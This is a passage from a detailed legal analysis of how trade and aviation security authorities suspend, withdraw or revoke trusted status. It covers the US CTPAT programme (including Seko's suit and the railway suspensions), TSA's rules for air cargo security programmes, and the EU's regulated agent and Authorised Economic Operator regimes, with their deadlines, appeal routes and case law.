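Courts do not usually treat lost income as irreparable, because the losing side can pay compensation at the end of the case. That reasoning is weaker against the federal government, which has sovereign immunity and so owes damages only where Congress has agreed to them. Kelly accepted that a loss the firm can never recover may sometimes be irreparable. But she would not treat every such loss that way, because anyone who had lost even one dollar to a federal agency would then meet the test.

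Lost customers and a damaged reputation can also count as irreparable harm, but Seko's evidence for them was thin. Seko relied on written declarations from its chief executive and its chief compliance officer, and called no witnesses at the hearing on 12 July. Kelly could not tell when the customers had left, why, or what would bring them back. Even if they had left because of the suspensions in May, that did not show that Seko would lose more customers while it was conditionally reinstated.

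Seko had also sent mixed signals about how urgent the matter was. On 7 June it asked for a faster timetable because delay would deprive a ruling of "much of its value", according to Trade Law Daily's *Seko Vies for Expedited Briefing in Suit on Type 86 Suspension* (2024). On 13 June, two days after it received the detailed facts, it asked CBP to agree to put the case on hold, and did so again on 21 June. Kelly took these requests as a sign that Seko was not suffering irreparable harm. They could equally show that Seko had got the information it most wanted and would rather settle than litigate. A firm in this position may weaken its claim for urgent relief by trying to settle with the agency.

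Kelly then reasoned more broadly that any broker that loses a privileged status will lose business, so if lost business were enough, every suspended firm would meet the requirement. She followed *Ninestar*, in which the same court refused to help a company the government had listed among firms whose goods it bars because of forced labour. She added that Seko had known the rules and the possible penalties.

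Another firm could avoid the problem of thin evidence by having its customers testify. The broader reason is harder to get around, but it is also more open to criticism, because a harm is no easier to repair when many firms suffer it. The reason can still be defended, because a court that granted an injunction to every firm with ordinary business losses would come close to creating the automatic stay that Congress left out of the CTPAT statute. A firm would probably have a better chance if it could show that it would run out of money before CBP decided.

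Seko's best precedent was *American Customs Brokers v. U.S. Customs Service* (1986), which another licensed broker had won. The customs service had indefinitely withdrawn that broker's immediate delivery privilege because of errors in its entry papers. The privilege allows goods to leave customs before the full paperwork is complete. Judge Restani found that the broker would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction.

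Kelly distinguished that case on two grounds. Seko could work again under its conditional reinstatement, whereas the earlier broker had lost its privilege indefinitely. The court in 1986 had also heard detailed testimony about the harm. The first ground gives an agency a fairly simple way to avoid an injunction by reinstating the firm on conditions before the hearing. This isn't necessarily a bad outcome, because the firm also gets its benefits back.

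The court never ruled on the rest of the case. The government's motion to dismiss was still pending when CBP rejected Seko's remedial plan, and on 22 August Seko told the court it was suffering irreparable harm every day. Seko withdrew the suit on 3 September without giving a reason, according to Supply Chain Dive. The court therefore did not decide whether a Type 86 filer or a CTPAT member has a property interest, whether the May letters gave adequate notice or whether it had jurisdiction. Kelly also did not have to consider when an agency may withhold its evidence altogether, because CBP had handed over the details a month before she ruled.

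The Entry Type 86 test later lost its purpose because it depended on the duty-free exemption for low-value shipments. On 30 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order suspending that exemption for all countries from 29 August.

### BNSF and Union Pacific

CBP had suspended two much larger members the year before. On 22 August 2023 it told the railways BNSF and Union Pacific that it was suspending their CTPAT certification for 90 days. Union Pacific says it was certified in December 2002, and BNSF joined the programme in 2003, according to Stagl.

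Neither railway told its customers why CBP had suspended it. BNSF declined to comment to Stagl beyond its customer notice, and CBP did not answer an email from Trains. CBP suspended both railways on the same day and for the same period, which suggests it had a common concern about them, but the public statements do not identify one.

Both railways said they expected no delays. Union Pacific's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Notification* (2023) told customers that the railway's security measures remained in place. BNSF said the suspension did not affect its customs bond, documents or clearance processes. Worrell's *Class I Briefs* reported that cross-border traffic continued as before.

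The railways had an interest in sounding calm, but Union Pacific's customer announcements give some indirect evidence that the calm was justified. The company posted one notice about the suspension in August, but four in six days when CBP closed the border crossings at Eagle Pass and El Paso that December. A closed crossing stops trains, while a railway that loses trusted status can still run them across the border.

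Union Pacific said it would appeal. The full 90 days would have ended on 20 November 2023, long before the statutory deadline for a decision on an appeal. Union Pacific's list of announcements runs to April 2024 and includes no notice of a reinstatement or an appeal result. BNSF does not seem to have announced a reinstatement date either. Customers who relied on these notices did not learn when the railways got their certification back.

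### The Canadian truckers' complaint

A nine-day suspension can hurt a small trucking firm more than a 90-day suspension hurts a railway. The Canadian Trucking Alliance, a federation of provincial trucking associations, described such a case in a complaint published in *CTA to CBP* (Canadian Transportation & Logistics, 15 November 2012). CBP had suspended a Canadian carrier from CTPAT without contacting it, and the carrier found out from its customers.

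According to Trucknews' *CTA to CBP*, the suspension badly damaged the carrier's standing with existing customers and made it lose several potential ones, worth tens of thousands of dollars in revenue. The carrier eventually learned that it was suspended over a few trailer seal incidents across several years, during which it had taken almost 200,000 shipments across the border.

The alliance put the carrier's violation rate at 0.00004 per cent, which cannot be right, because it would mean less than a tenth of one violation in 200,000 shipments. If the alliance meant 0.00004 as a proportion, the carrier had about eight violations, or one in every 25,000 shipments. The corrected figure still supports the complaint, because even a careful carrier will have an occasional bad seal over that many crossings, though CBP might answer that a smuggler needs only one bad seal.

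The alliance had been making similar complaints for at least four years. According to GHY Tradelines (2008), it said in October 2008 that carriers received notice of suspension by post with no explanation and could lose their status for one to five years over a missing seal. The shipper is supposed to attach the seal when it loads the trailer, but if the driver fails to notice that it is missing, the carrier, like the brokers in Entry Type 86, is blamed for someone else's mistake. The alliance asked for progressive discipline, with warning letters first and heavier penalties if a carrier did not improve, according to Trucknews' *CTA discovers ‘draconian’ C-TPAT rule enforcement*.

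The complaints had some effect. In June 2013, after meetings with the Canadian and American trucking associations, the Department of Homeland Security published a description of how it would handle suspensions, removals, appeals and reinstatements. Trucknews' *CTA gives thumbs up to greater transparency on C-TPAT suspensions and appeals* lists the main promises:

- CBP would not immediately suspend a member that discovered a breach and reported it;
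- it would not suspend members automatically after a breach, and would review the cause before deciding;
- a suspension letter would "clearly articulate the reasons".

The first promise addresses the worry that honest reporting leads to punishment. The department reasoned that a firm that finds its own breach has shown that its security procedures work. But the department kept the power to suspend a member immediately. It also did not adopt the alliance's graduated warnings and penalties, at least in the promises that Trucknews reported. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Changes in the Works for Canadian Shipments to the U.S* (2013) called the changes new regulations, although the department had published an account of its own process.

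CBP's later record on these promises is mixed. In the years that GAO audited, CBP completed far fewer post-incident analyses than suspensions and removals, so it must have taken many of those actions without one, though it may have reviewed the cases less formally. CBP arguably kept the third promise in 2024, because its letters to Seko stated a reason. That promise did not cover the facts behind the reason, which Seko did not receive until 11 June.

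## Air cargo: withdrawing a security approval in the United States and the European Union

A firm that CBP suspends from CTPAT can usually go on trading, but a freight forwarder that loses TSA's approval of its security programme has to stop sending cargo by air. TSA's procedure is much more definite than CBP's, perhaps because the loss is so severe. Section 1540.301 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which dates from 2009, sets a deadline for almost every step.

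### Who holds an approval

A security programme sets out how a firm will keep explosives and unauthorised people off aircraft. TSA writes a standard programme for each type of business and may agree to changes for a particular firm. Under TSA's *Approval, amendment, annual renewal, and withdrawal of approval of the security program* (2011) and the neighbouring rules, a forwarder may share its programme only with people who need to know. A forwarder accused of a breach may therefore be unable to show its customers the rule it allegedly broke.

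Section 1540.301 applies to every holder of an aviation security programme, including airlines and airports, but two other groups matter most for cargo. One is the indirect air carrier, a firm, usually a freight forwarder, that arranges to send goods by air without holding a certificate to operate aircraft. There are about 3,800 indirect air carriers, according to TSA's *Frequency of Renewal Cycle for Indirect Air Carrier Security Programs* (2024), and they range from large corporations to people working alone at home.

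The other group consists of certified cargo screening facilities, which are shippers, manufacturers and warehouses that screen cargo before it reaches the airport. Each certification covers a single site. If a facility moves, TSA withdraws its certification and checks the new premises from scratch, even if the firm has done nothing wrong (part 1549, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, 2025).

Losing approval may harm a screening facility less than a forwarder. A manufacturer can have someone else screen its goods, and a company with several certified sites may be able to move the work to another site. But an independent screening warehouse with a single site may have little work left.

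### The ordinary route

TSA may withdraw an approval if it determines that continued operation is "contrary to security and the public interest". Under the CTPAT statute, a failure to meet any one requirement is enough. TSA has to make a broader judgment about the firm, at least on paper, although the rule defines neither term and a single serious breach could presumably satisfy both. The Code of Federal Regulations then lays out the following steps:

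1. TSA serves a written notice of proposed withdrawal, with the facts, the charges and the law or order on which it relies.
2. The firm has 15 calendar days from receipt to reply in writing with facts and legal arguments.
3. A designated TSA official considers the reply and either drops the proposal or withdraws the approval.
4. A withdrawal takes effect when the firm receives it, or 15 calendar days after service if that comes first.
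5. The firm has 15 calendar days from receipt to petition for reconsideration.
6. The head of TSA, whom the rule still calls the Assistant Secretary, has 15 calendar days from receiving the petition to cancel the withdrawal or affirm it.

TSA's own rule requires the notice to include facts, so it has to contain more than CBP's first letters to Seko did. But the deciding official may consider "all information available", which could include material left out of the notice, and the rule does not require TSA to let the firm reply again if that happens.

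The third step has no deadline, but the firm keeps its approval until TSA decides, so the risk of delay falls on TSA. A forwarder that TSA suspects of passing off unvetted cargo as safe can continue to tender cargo throughout the 15 days allowed for a reply and for however long the official then takes. Under CTPAT, by contrast, CBP normally pauses a member's benefits while it investigates.

Once TSA decides, the firm has no time to wind down. A forwarder loses its approval as soon as an inspector hands over the withdrawal, even if it has cargo on its trucks. The alternative date of 15 days after service matters only when delivery is slow or the firm avoids it. Service by certified mail counts from the date of mailing, so a firm that refuses to sign for the letter still loses its approval 15 days after the mailing date.

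### Reconsideration and the courts

A petition for reconsideration does not stay the withdrawal. The firm can ask for a stay, but it has to ask the designated official who decided that its operation is contrary to security. The rule sets no criteria for granting a stay and no deadline for answering the request.

Suppose a forwarder receives a notice on 1 March and replies on 16 March, the last possible day. On 30 March TSA delivers the withdrawal by hand, and the forwarder stops work. If it petitions the same day, the head of TSA should decide by 14 April. If it takes its full 15 days to petition, the decision is due by 29 April. A forwarder that wins could therefore be shut for two weeks to a month, whereas a CTPAT member may wait 180 days for its appeal.

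Those dates assume that TSA keeps to its timetable, but it can take longer in two ways. First, the petition goes to the designated official, who must pass it to the head of the agency but has no deadline. Second, TSA may extend any time limit for good cause. A firm that wants an extension must ask in writing at least two days before the deadline. TSA can grant itself an extension without meeting that condition, and the rule does not limit how long that extension can be.

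The TSA head's decision is a final order that a court can review, so a forwarder avoids the dispute Seko faced over whether a decision was final. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section, challenges to TSA orders go straight to a federal court of appeals. The firm has 60 days to file, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Review* (2026), but a court may accept a late petition if the firm had reasonable grounds for the delay.

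A forwarder also has a better claim to constitutional protection than a CTPAT member. Its approval now lasts three years, and TSA can withdraw it earlier only on the stated ground, which supports a property interest under *Roth*. The government could reply that "the public interest" is too vague to limit TSA, but the rule pairs it with security and requires TSA to prove its case with facts.

If due process applies, the next question under *Mathews* is whether a written procedure is enough, which would depend largely on the dispute. An official can decide from documents whether a forwarder checked a shipper's identity. It is harder to decide from documents whether a warehouse worker lied about screening a pallet, and a hearing might prevent a mistake there.

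### Emergency withdrawal

TSA can skip the first three steps if it finds that an aviation security emergency requires immediate action and makes the usual procedure contrary to the public interest. The withdrawal takes effect when the firm receives the notice, which must include a "brief statement" of the facts, charges and law.

The firm can then petition on the same 15-day timetable, but the petition does not delay the withdrawal. It is unclear whether the firm can request a stay. The emergency paragraph refers back to the ordinary petition procedure, which includes the right to request one, but does not otherwise mention stays. A firm should probably request one anyway.

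Under the emergency route, the firm loses the 15 days it would ordinarily have to persuade an official to drop the matter. That loss could be serious if TSA has mixed up two shippers.

Section 1540.301 gives TSA no milder interim measure, such as suspension, so an official with a serious but unproven suspicion must either let the firm carry on or declare an emergency. However, TSA can also amend a firm's security programme, and it might use an emergency amendment to make a forwarder apply extra checks or stop using a particular site while inspectors investigate. That would resemble a partial suspension, although the rules on amendments do not describe it as one.

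The amendment rules also produce an odd result when compared with the withdrawal rules. The comparison below uses the part 1549 provisions for screening facilities.

| | Amendment by TSA | Emergency amendment | Withdrawal | Emergency withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond beforehand | At least 30 days | None | 15 days | None |
| Takes effect | At least 30 days after notice of the decision | On receipt | On receipt, or 15 days after service if earlier | On receipt |
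| Effect of a petition | Automatic stay | No stay | No automatic stay; the firm may request one | No automatic stay |

A facility that objects to an amendment to its programme thus gets twice as long to respond as one facing withdrawal of its approval, and it also gets an automatic stay. This makes some sense, because TSA may amend a programme just to adopt a better procedure, in which case a month's delay does little harm, whereas it starts a withdrawal because it judges the firm unsafe. But that judgment could be wrong, and TSA already has the emergency route for firms that cannot safely operate for another two weeks.

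### Renewal and return

Until March 2024, forwarders had to renew their approval every year. TSA then extended the period to three years, matching the period for screening facilities. An airline pilots' association objected that TSA would have fewer chances to discover new threats, and that forwarders' high staff turnover made at least an annual check necessary.

TSA answered that its inspections did not depend on renewals. In any three-year period, each forwarder would get at least one comprehensive inspection and two targeted ones, and firms with a poor record would get more. TSA also cited section 1540.301 as a safeguard, because that section lets it withdraw an approval at any time.

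This answer leaves out one advantage that annual renewal gave TSA. Refusing to renew a firm's approval also ends it, and the renewal rules in parts 1548 and 1549 do not provide for notice of the charges, time to reply or a petition. (An approval does stay in force while TSA considers a renewal application that arrived on time.) With annual renewal, TSA never had to wait much more than a year to drop a doubtful forwarder this way. Now it may have to wait three years, so it will presumably use the withdrawal procedure more often, which is better for forwarders because that procedure requires TSA to give its reasons.

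A firm that loses its approval cannot get a new one for a year unless TSA makes an exception. The bar seems to apply only to the firm itself, so its owners could set up a new company. However, every owner, director and officer of an applicant forwarder must sign a statement saying whether they held such a role in a firm whose programme TSA withdrew. TSA can then decide whether approving the new company would be contrary to security. For a screening facility, only the senior manager or representative in control of the site must make this declaration.

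The disclosure rule seems a sensible compromise. An automatic ban on everyone connected with a failed firm would exclude even a director who had tried to fix its problems, but without any disclosure the people responsible could start again under another name within weeks.

### Withdrawals that became public

TSA does not seem to publish a count of withdrawals. In its 2024 rule, TSA estimated that 257 forwarders left the programme in 2022, but the figure comes from a model of the industry's size and covers departures for any reason. Most of those firms probably closed, merged or gave up air freight. The evidence on actual withdrawals is mainly a few cases that TSA announced or the trade press reported.

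In one case, TSA revoked the approval of Professional Export Services, a forwarder in Eagan, Minnesota. According to Government Technology's *TSA Revokes Air Cargo Security Program Approval*, the company had given passenger airlines at least 48 shipments from unknown shippers, among other violations. A known shipper is a customer that an airline or forwarder has vetted under TSA's rules. At the time, whether a shipper was known largely determined whether its cargo could travel on passenger aircraft.

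TSA told passenger airlines nationwide to stop accepting the company's cargo. An airline that took a shipment from an unauthorized forwarder risked a civil fine of up to $25,000 per violation, FreightWaves reported. Because airlines have a financial reason to refuse the forwarder's cargo, TSA can largely rely on them to enforce a withdrawal and doesn't need to watch the forwarder's warehouse.

It also means that the firm's most important business partners learn of the withdrawal at once. A CTPAT member under investigation may still appear as "Certified" to its customers, whereas Professional Export Services' name and alleged violations appeared in the press. Such a public accusation strengthens a firm's claim under *Roth* to a chance to clear its name. TSA could hardly have kept the revocation secret from the airlines, but it did not need to publish the number of shipments involved.

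In the same year TSA revoked the approvals of J.H. World Express in Los Angeles and Inter-Shipping Corp. in Miami, and refused to re-approve Aramex International Courier. Congressional investigators had criticised the agency for inspecting too few forwarders and doing too little to enforce the known-shipper rules. That criticism may help explain the cluster, but three or four cases are too few to show that TSA had changed its policy.

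J.H. World Express could reapply after 90 days, according to Aviation Week. That wait is much shorter than the one-year bar, so either TSA made an exception or the case came before the bar existed. The firm's offence was "repeated security infractions", which suggests TSA had given it earlier chances.

FreightWaves reported that TSA also revoked the certifications of screening facilities belonging to two large forwarders, Kintetsu World Express of Japan and Schenker of Germany. Because TSA certifies each site separately, neither company had to stop screening everywhere over a problem in one building, which probably limited the damage to both.

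### Fines instead of withdrawal

TSA can often fine the firm instead and let it keep operating. In one case an administrative law judge, who hears disputes within the agency, fined Alaska Airlines $30,000 for accepting cargo from unknown shippers. The penalty was $5,000 for each of the six violations the judge found. On appeal, TSA upheld the decision in part and reversed it in part.

Withdrawing an airline's security programme over six shipments would have grounded a large carrier. The power to withdraw is of little use against a firm the public depends on, at least for ordinary breaches, but TSA can realistically impose a fine. A small forwarder lacks this protection because its customers can use another forwarder.

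The fullest court ruling on a cargo firm's security programme also concerns a fine. In *Suburban Air Freight, Inc. v. Transportation Security Administration*, Judge Tatel (2013) reviewed an $18,000 penalty against a small airline that flew packages for DHL. In October 2009 a TSA inspector watched DHL employees load one of the airline's aircraft at Richmond, Virginia. The pilot, the only crew member, told the inspector that he had "verified his own ID". He stood with his back to the aircraft for part of the loading and did not inspect the cargo afterwards.

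Suburban's programme required an employee or authorised representative to check each crew member's identity, and allowed only those people to keep custody of the cargo. The company argued that a single pilot could not be a "crew", that nobody else had been there to check him, and that DHL had already screened the packages. Tatel rejected all three arguments. Suburban could have made DHL its representative for the identity check, and it was up to TSA to decide how much duplication aviation security needed.

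Suburban also argued that the packages were not legally "cargo", because TSA had never produced the air waybill for that flight. The court accepted evidence that DHL used waybills for every shipment, and noted that Suburban had raised the point only shortly before its hearing. The timing matters for a forwarder facing withdrawal, because it has only 15 days to find its best arguments and put them in writing.

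The court deferred to TSA's reading of the programme, as courts then did when an agency interpreted its own regulations. The Supreme Court narrowed that kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), so a firm with a truly ambiguous programme may now have a somewhat better chance in court. The narrower rule would not have helped Suburban much, because Tatel thought the wording was clear.

Finally, the company complained that TSA had not given it fair notice of what it expected. Tatel answered that Suburban had agreed to the programme, had discussed these requirements with inspectors before the flight, and had been able to argue its case in an adversarial hearing. To contest an $18,000 penalty, Suburban got a hearing before a judge, an appeal within TSA and a review in court, and it could keep flying during the more than three and a half years this took. If TSA had instead withdrawn its approval,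 section 1540.301 would have guaranteed Suburban 15 days to respond in writing.

The difference is partly justified. TSA can wait for a hearing before imposing a fine without putting aircraft at risk, because a fine punishes something that has already happened, while a withdrawal is meant to prevent the next incident. This justifies acting before a hearing, but it does not explain why the firm gets no hearing afterwards, when it has already stopped work. TSA's best defence is probably speed, since a firm that has closed may prefer an answer on paper in 15 days to a full hearing in six months, but the rule could let the firm choose between them.

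TSA has sometimes imposed fines for breaches of the main duty it trusts a firm to perform. Workers at OHL Solutions in Indianapolis put stickers on unscreened cargo marking it as screened, and falsified records to hide this. The company agreed to pay $1 million, which Air Cargo News' *Fined for screening failure* (2012) described as TSA's largest regulatory fine against a cargo business for intentional violations. The site had closed in February 2011, according to Fox News, so withdrawing approval by then would have achieved nothing there.

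Air Cargo Screening & Solutions, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in June 2022 to making false statements about screening at Houston's main airport. In April 2023, the court fined it $415,508.16, which included its profits from the screenings it had skipped, according to *Cargo company fined for failing to screen for explosives* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas. A criminal case can punish a dishonest screener, but this one took ten months to go from plea to sentence, so TSA needs its power to withdraw approval to stop such a screener from operating.

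Court rulings on withdrawal are hard to find, so firms have to reason from related cases. In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an emergency amendment, challenged by an airport board, that added cybersecurity measures to airport security programmes (Mealey's, *D.C. Circuit Panel Denies Airport Board Challenge To Cybersecurity Amendment*, 2026). The ruling confirms that TSA can include requirements on a fairly wide range of subjects in a security programme, and a firm must then meet all of them to keep its approval.

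The D.C. Circuit restated its general approach in *Saad Bin Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026), which concerned the No Fly List of people barred from boarding aircraft. According to the text on FindLaw, the court will overturn a TSA order that is arbitrary, unlawful or unsupported by substantial evidence, and it reviews constitutional claims afresh. A forwarder would therefore do better to argue that TSA denied it a fair procedure than to ask judges to reassess the risk it poses.

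### Regulated agents and known consignors in the European Union

TSA based its model for screening facilities partly on Britain and Ireland, which already had known consignors, firms that secure their own goods before handing them over for air transport. TSA noted in 2009 that British known consignors screened close to half of the cargo that airlines would otherwise have had to screen. EU law recognises both known consignors and regulated agents, which are forwarders, handlers and others that apply security controls to other firms' cargo.

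The EU's detailed rules are in chapter 6 of Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998. A national authority approves each site and must recheck it at least every five years. Under the text adopted in 2015, the authority must withdraw a site's status once it is no longer satisfied that the site complies with EU aviation security law. Unlike TSA, which "may" withdraw an approval and has to consider the public interest, the European authority has no discretion over withdrawal once it reaches that conclusion, but it still has to judge whether a particular lapse means that the site no longer complies.

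After withdrawing the status, the authority must make sure that the Union database on supply chain security shows the change immediately, and in any case within 24 hours. The deadline runs from the withdrawal, so it does not speed up the investigation beforehand. Still, 24 hours is a short time to notify the whole EU, and TSA's rule has no equivalent deadline.

The database has this effect because member states recognise each other's approvals. Suppose a Polish factory is a known consignor and sends a pallet to a regulated agent in Spain. The agent must check the factory's status in the database before treating the pallet as secure. If the Polish authority has withdrawn that status, the pallet needs screening before it can fly, and the Spanish authority doesn't have to make its own decision.

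The entry means that the factory's goods are no longer accepted as secure cargo, but it does not ban them from aircraft. A known consignor that loses its status faces delays and screening costs, and some goods are hard to screen without opening sealed packages. A regulated agent suffers more, because customers pay it to apply controls that it can no longer certify. The database also spreads a mistaken withdrawal as quickly as a correct one.

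Chapter 6 leaves the procedure for challenging a withdrawal to national law. In Germany, where the Federal Aviation Office approves these firms, a firm can object to the office and then go to an administrative court. Under the general German rules, an objection suspends the decision while the office reconsiders, so the firm keeps its status unless a statute rules out the suspension or the office orders immediate enforcement. The office has an obvious reason to order immediate enforcement if it thinks a site is insecure. A firm that loses the suspension can ask the court to restore it.

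The Commission has repeatedly amended the 2015 regulation, so a firm facing withdrawal should check the deadlines in the current consolidated text. Named European cases comparable to Professional Export Services are hard to find, which makes it difficult to judge how strictly national authorities apply the duty to withdraw.

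## The EU's Authorised Economic Operators: suspension, revocation and the right to be heard

Congress left CBP to decide what warning a CTPAT member gets before it loses its benefits, but EU law entitles a trusted trader, called an Authorised Economic Operator (AEO), to the authority's reasons and 30 days to answer them. The main rules are in the Union Customs Code, Regulation 952/2013, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/2446* (2015) sets most of the deadlines. National customs authorities grant AEO status and take it away, but every member state recognises it.

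A firm can hold either or both of two AEO authorisations. With the authorisation for customs simplifications (AEOC), it can qualify for simpler paperwork. With the one for security and safety (AEOS), it can send less data before goods leave the EU. Holders of either undergo fewer physical and documentary checks than other traders.

Under Article 39 of the Code, every AEO needs a clean record on customs and tax rules, good control of its goods and records, and sound finances. An AEOC must also show professional competence, and an AEOS must show that its premises, staff and business partners are secure.

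### Thirty days to answer

Article 22(6) of the Code requires customs to tell a firm the grounds for a decision that would adversely affect it, and to let the firm respond, before taking that decision. Article 8 of the Delegated Regulation gives the firm 30 days to respond, twice what TSA allows a freight forwarder.

The duty covers suspensions as well as revocations. According to Agencia Tributaria's *2016 OAS Guidelines* (2016), the Spanish tax agency's English version of the AEO guidance, the letter should set out customs' findings and its assessment of them, and warn that customs may suspend the firm unless it corrects the problem. The firm can therefore use the 30 days to dispute the findings, correct the problem or do both. If the correction satisfies customs, the firm keeps its status.

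Customs can act without first hearing the firm in a few cases. The most important is where the nature or level of a threat to security and safety, health, the environment or consumers requires it. Customs may then suspend the firm immediately, though Agencia Tributaria advises authorities to use this option sparingly. Another exception applies where a warning would prejudice a fraud investigation, for example by giving a suspected smuggler a month to destroy its records.

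These exceptions remove only the right to be heard before the decision. Customs must still give reasons in the decision and mention the right of appeal, so a firm that loses its status without warning should at least learn why. CBP also gave Seko a reason, but Seko had to wait for the facts behind it.

When customs has a serious suspicion that fits neither exception, it must give the firm 30 days' warning before suspending its benefits, whereas CBP can suspend them while it investigates. By the time an interim suspension could begin, customs may have finished much of the investigation the suspension was meant to allow for. The EU therefore accepts some risk that a compromised firm will stay trusted for a few more weeks. That risk is limited because an AEO is entitled to fewer checks but is not exempt from them, and customs can still open the containers it is worried about.

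### When customs must suspend, and for how long

Customs reassesses a firm's status when the relevant law changes, when its monitoring makes this necessary, or when the firm or another authority sends it information. An aviation authority that withdraws a site's air cargo approval might be the source, for example. Under Article 16 of the Delegated Regulation, customs "shall" then suspend the status, instead of revoking it, in three situations:

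- it may have grounds to revoke but lacks the evidence to decide;
- the firm falls short of the requirements, but it is appropriate to give it time to put things right;
- the firm itself asks for a suspension because it temporarily cannot meet them.

In the first situation, Article 17 normally limits the suspension to 30 days, but the limit does not apply if customs thinks the firm may no longer have a clean record. The suspension then lasts until customs has established whether the firm, the person who runs or controls it, or the person responsible for its customs affairs has committed a serious infringement or repeated ones. That could take as long as a criminal inquiry, so a firm can be suspended for longer over a suspicion about a manager than over a proven security failing, such as a hole in its fence.

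An open-ended suspension is hard on a firm that turns out to be innocent, especially as customs needs only to consider that the firm "may not" meet the criterion. The argument for it is that a firm can easily fix a physical fault such as a broken fence, but has no similar way to regain customs' trust when its director might be a smuggler. But a long time limit, or a duty to review the suspension every few months, would have addressed that concern without leaving the end date open.

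The short list of people at least limits how widely customs can search for a reason to act. In *Deutsche Post* (2019), a German customs office rechecking existing authorisations had asked for the tax numbers of a broad group of people, including members of the supervisory board. The Court of Justice of the European Union allowed it to ask only about those who ran the company or controlled its management, and those in charge of customs matters.

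When a firm needs time to fix a problem, it tells customs what it will do and how long it needs, and the suspension lasts that long. Customs can extend the suspension at the firm's request and then add up to 30 days to check the work. This is close to CTPAT's corrective action plan, except that the firm proposes the timetable. The firm has little reason to ask for too much time, because it stays suspended throughout.

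The Agencia Tributaria gives a less flexible timetable than the regulation, with 30 days and a possible 30 more. The regulation is binding law, so a firm that needs 45 days to install a new alarm system should rely on it and ask for 45 days.

In the guidance's example, a firm asks for its own suspension while it replaces the computer system that tracks its goods. The firm loses its benefits for a time but avoids a finding that it broke the rules. Customs should agree only if the reason and the plan are reasonable, and a firm may not use the request simply to delay a revocation.

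A suspension ends when its period expires unless customs lifts it earlier or revokes the status. If customs intends to revoke, it can extend the suspension until the revocation takes effect. Under the wording of Article 18, a firm therefore regains its status if customs does nothing, whereas CBP removes a CTPAT member that does not respond adequately in time.

### Losing half of the status

A firm with both AEOC and AEOS status can lose one and keep the other, because competence is a criterion only for AEOC and security only for AEOS. Article 30 of the Delegated Regulation, as the European Commission adopted it in 2015, provides for this explicitly. The article has no similar rule for the three criteria that both statuses share, but a firm that fails one of those no longer qualifies for either.

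| Criterion the firm fails | AEOC (simplifications) | AEOS (security and safety) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean customs and tax record | Suspended | Suspended |
| Control of goods and records | Suspended | Suspended |
| Solvency | Suspended | Suspended |
| Professional competence | Suspended | Remains valid |
| Security standards | Remains valid | Suspended |

Under Article 30, the criterion a firm has failed determines which authorisation it loses, so the penalty matches the fault. If a firm's only qualified customs specialist resigns, its declarations may become unreliable, but its warehouse is as secure as before. CBP, by contrast, largely chooses which benefits to deny a CTPAT member.

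When customs suspends a firm's AEO status, it must also suspend any of the firm's other permits that are based on AEO status in general or on the particular criterion the firm has failed. Centralised clearance, for example, lets a firm deal with its home customs office for goods that arrive in another member state. Only an AEOC can have this permission, so a firm suspended as an AEOC loses it too. A permit based only on the firm's solvency would stay in force after a suspension for poor security, because that suspension does not cast doubt on the firm's finances.

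If customs suspends one of the firm's other permits, the AEO authorisation is not automatically suspended too, so the firm doesn't lose all its authorisations over a mistake in a minor procedure. Customs may still reassess the AEO status if the same facts are relevant to it. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2015/2447 treats revocation in much the same way.

### A warehouse break-in

Suppose a freight forwarder is both an AEOC and an AEOS, and thieves break into its warehouse through a damaged fence. The dates below are invented, but the steps follow the regulation.

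| Date | Event | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Thieves break in, and the firm tells customs the next day | A firm must report anything that may affect its status |
| 10 February | Inspectors find the damaged fence and two cameras that do not work | Customs reassesses the authorisation |
| 16 February | The firm receives a letter with the findings and a warning of suspension | Customs must state its grounds; the firm has until 18 March to reply |
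| 16 March | The firm replies that it has replaced the cameras but needs 45 more days for the fence | The firm must say what it will do and how long it will take |
| 24 March | The firm receives a decision suspending it as an AEOS | The suspension runs for the 45 days, to 8 May |
| 4 May | The builders finish the fence | |
| 8 May | Customs extends the suspension so that it can check the work | It may add up to 30 days, to 7 June |
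| 22 May | Customs is satisfied and lifts the suspension | The authorisation is valid again |

The forwarder is without AEOS status for 59 days. It remains an AEOC throughout, so it keeps its centralised clearance. Goods already under a customs procedure on 24 March are unaffected. The forwarder presumably also keeps some of the lighter checks, since those are available to both kinds of AEO, though customs can consider the break-in when deciding what to inspect.

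The forwarder remains officially secure for the 49 days between the break-in and the suspension. If the inspectors had found signs that someone was hiding explosives in outgoing freight, customs could have used the security exception to suspend the firm on 10 February and heard its side later.

If the firm had finished the fence by 16 March, customs could have closed the case without suspending the firm. Unless customs has the facts wrong, a firm in this position should probably spend its first week finding builders and leave the legal argument until later.

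### Revocation and the three-year bar

Under Article 28 of the Code, customs must revoke AEO status if the firm did not meet one of the conditions or no longer does. But customs must instead suspend a firm that can correct the fault in a reasonable time, so revocation is mainly for firms that fail to do so and for faults that cannot be corrected, such as a serious customs offence.

Annulment is more severe than suspension or revocation because it normally applies from the day the status began, as if the firm had never been an AEO. Customs must annul the status if it was granted on incorrect or incomplete information, the firm knew or should have known this, and the correct information would have led to a different decision. Unlike the CTPAT rule on false information, this rule also covers firms that were merely careless.

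A firm that loses AEO status often has to wait three years before it can apply again. Article 11 of the Delegated Regulation generally bars a new application to customs for one year after a revocation, but extends this to three years for AEO status. The three-year bar also applies after an annulment.

As worded, though, the bar covers only firms that lost their status because they "failed to fulfil an obligation" under the decision granting it. A firm that lost its status because it ran short of money could argue that it failed a condition, not an obligation, and so may reapply as soon as its finances recover. A firm that gives up its status voluntarily also seems to avoid the bar. Firms expecting revocation therefore have a reason to give up their status first, and customs has a reason to finish the revocation quickly.

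The three-year bar is long for a firm whose customers insist on AEO status. It makes sense after a fraud, because customs needs time to see whether the people in charge have changed. It is harder to justify for a firm that lost its status over poor records and has since replaced its managers, but the regulation gives customs no express power to shorten it.

### Appeals and stays

A firm can appeal against any customs decision that concerns it directly and individually. Article 44 of the Code requires member states to offer at least two stages of appeal. The first may be to customs itself, and the second must be to a higher independent body, usually a court. The procedure must allow a prompt decision, but the Code sets no deadline, so the wait depends on the country.

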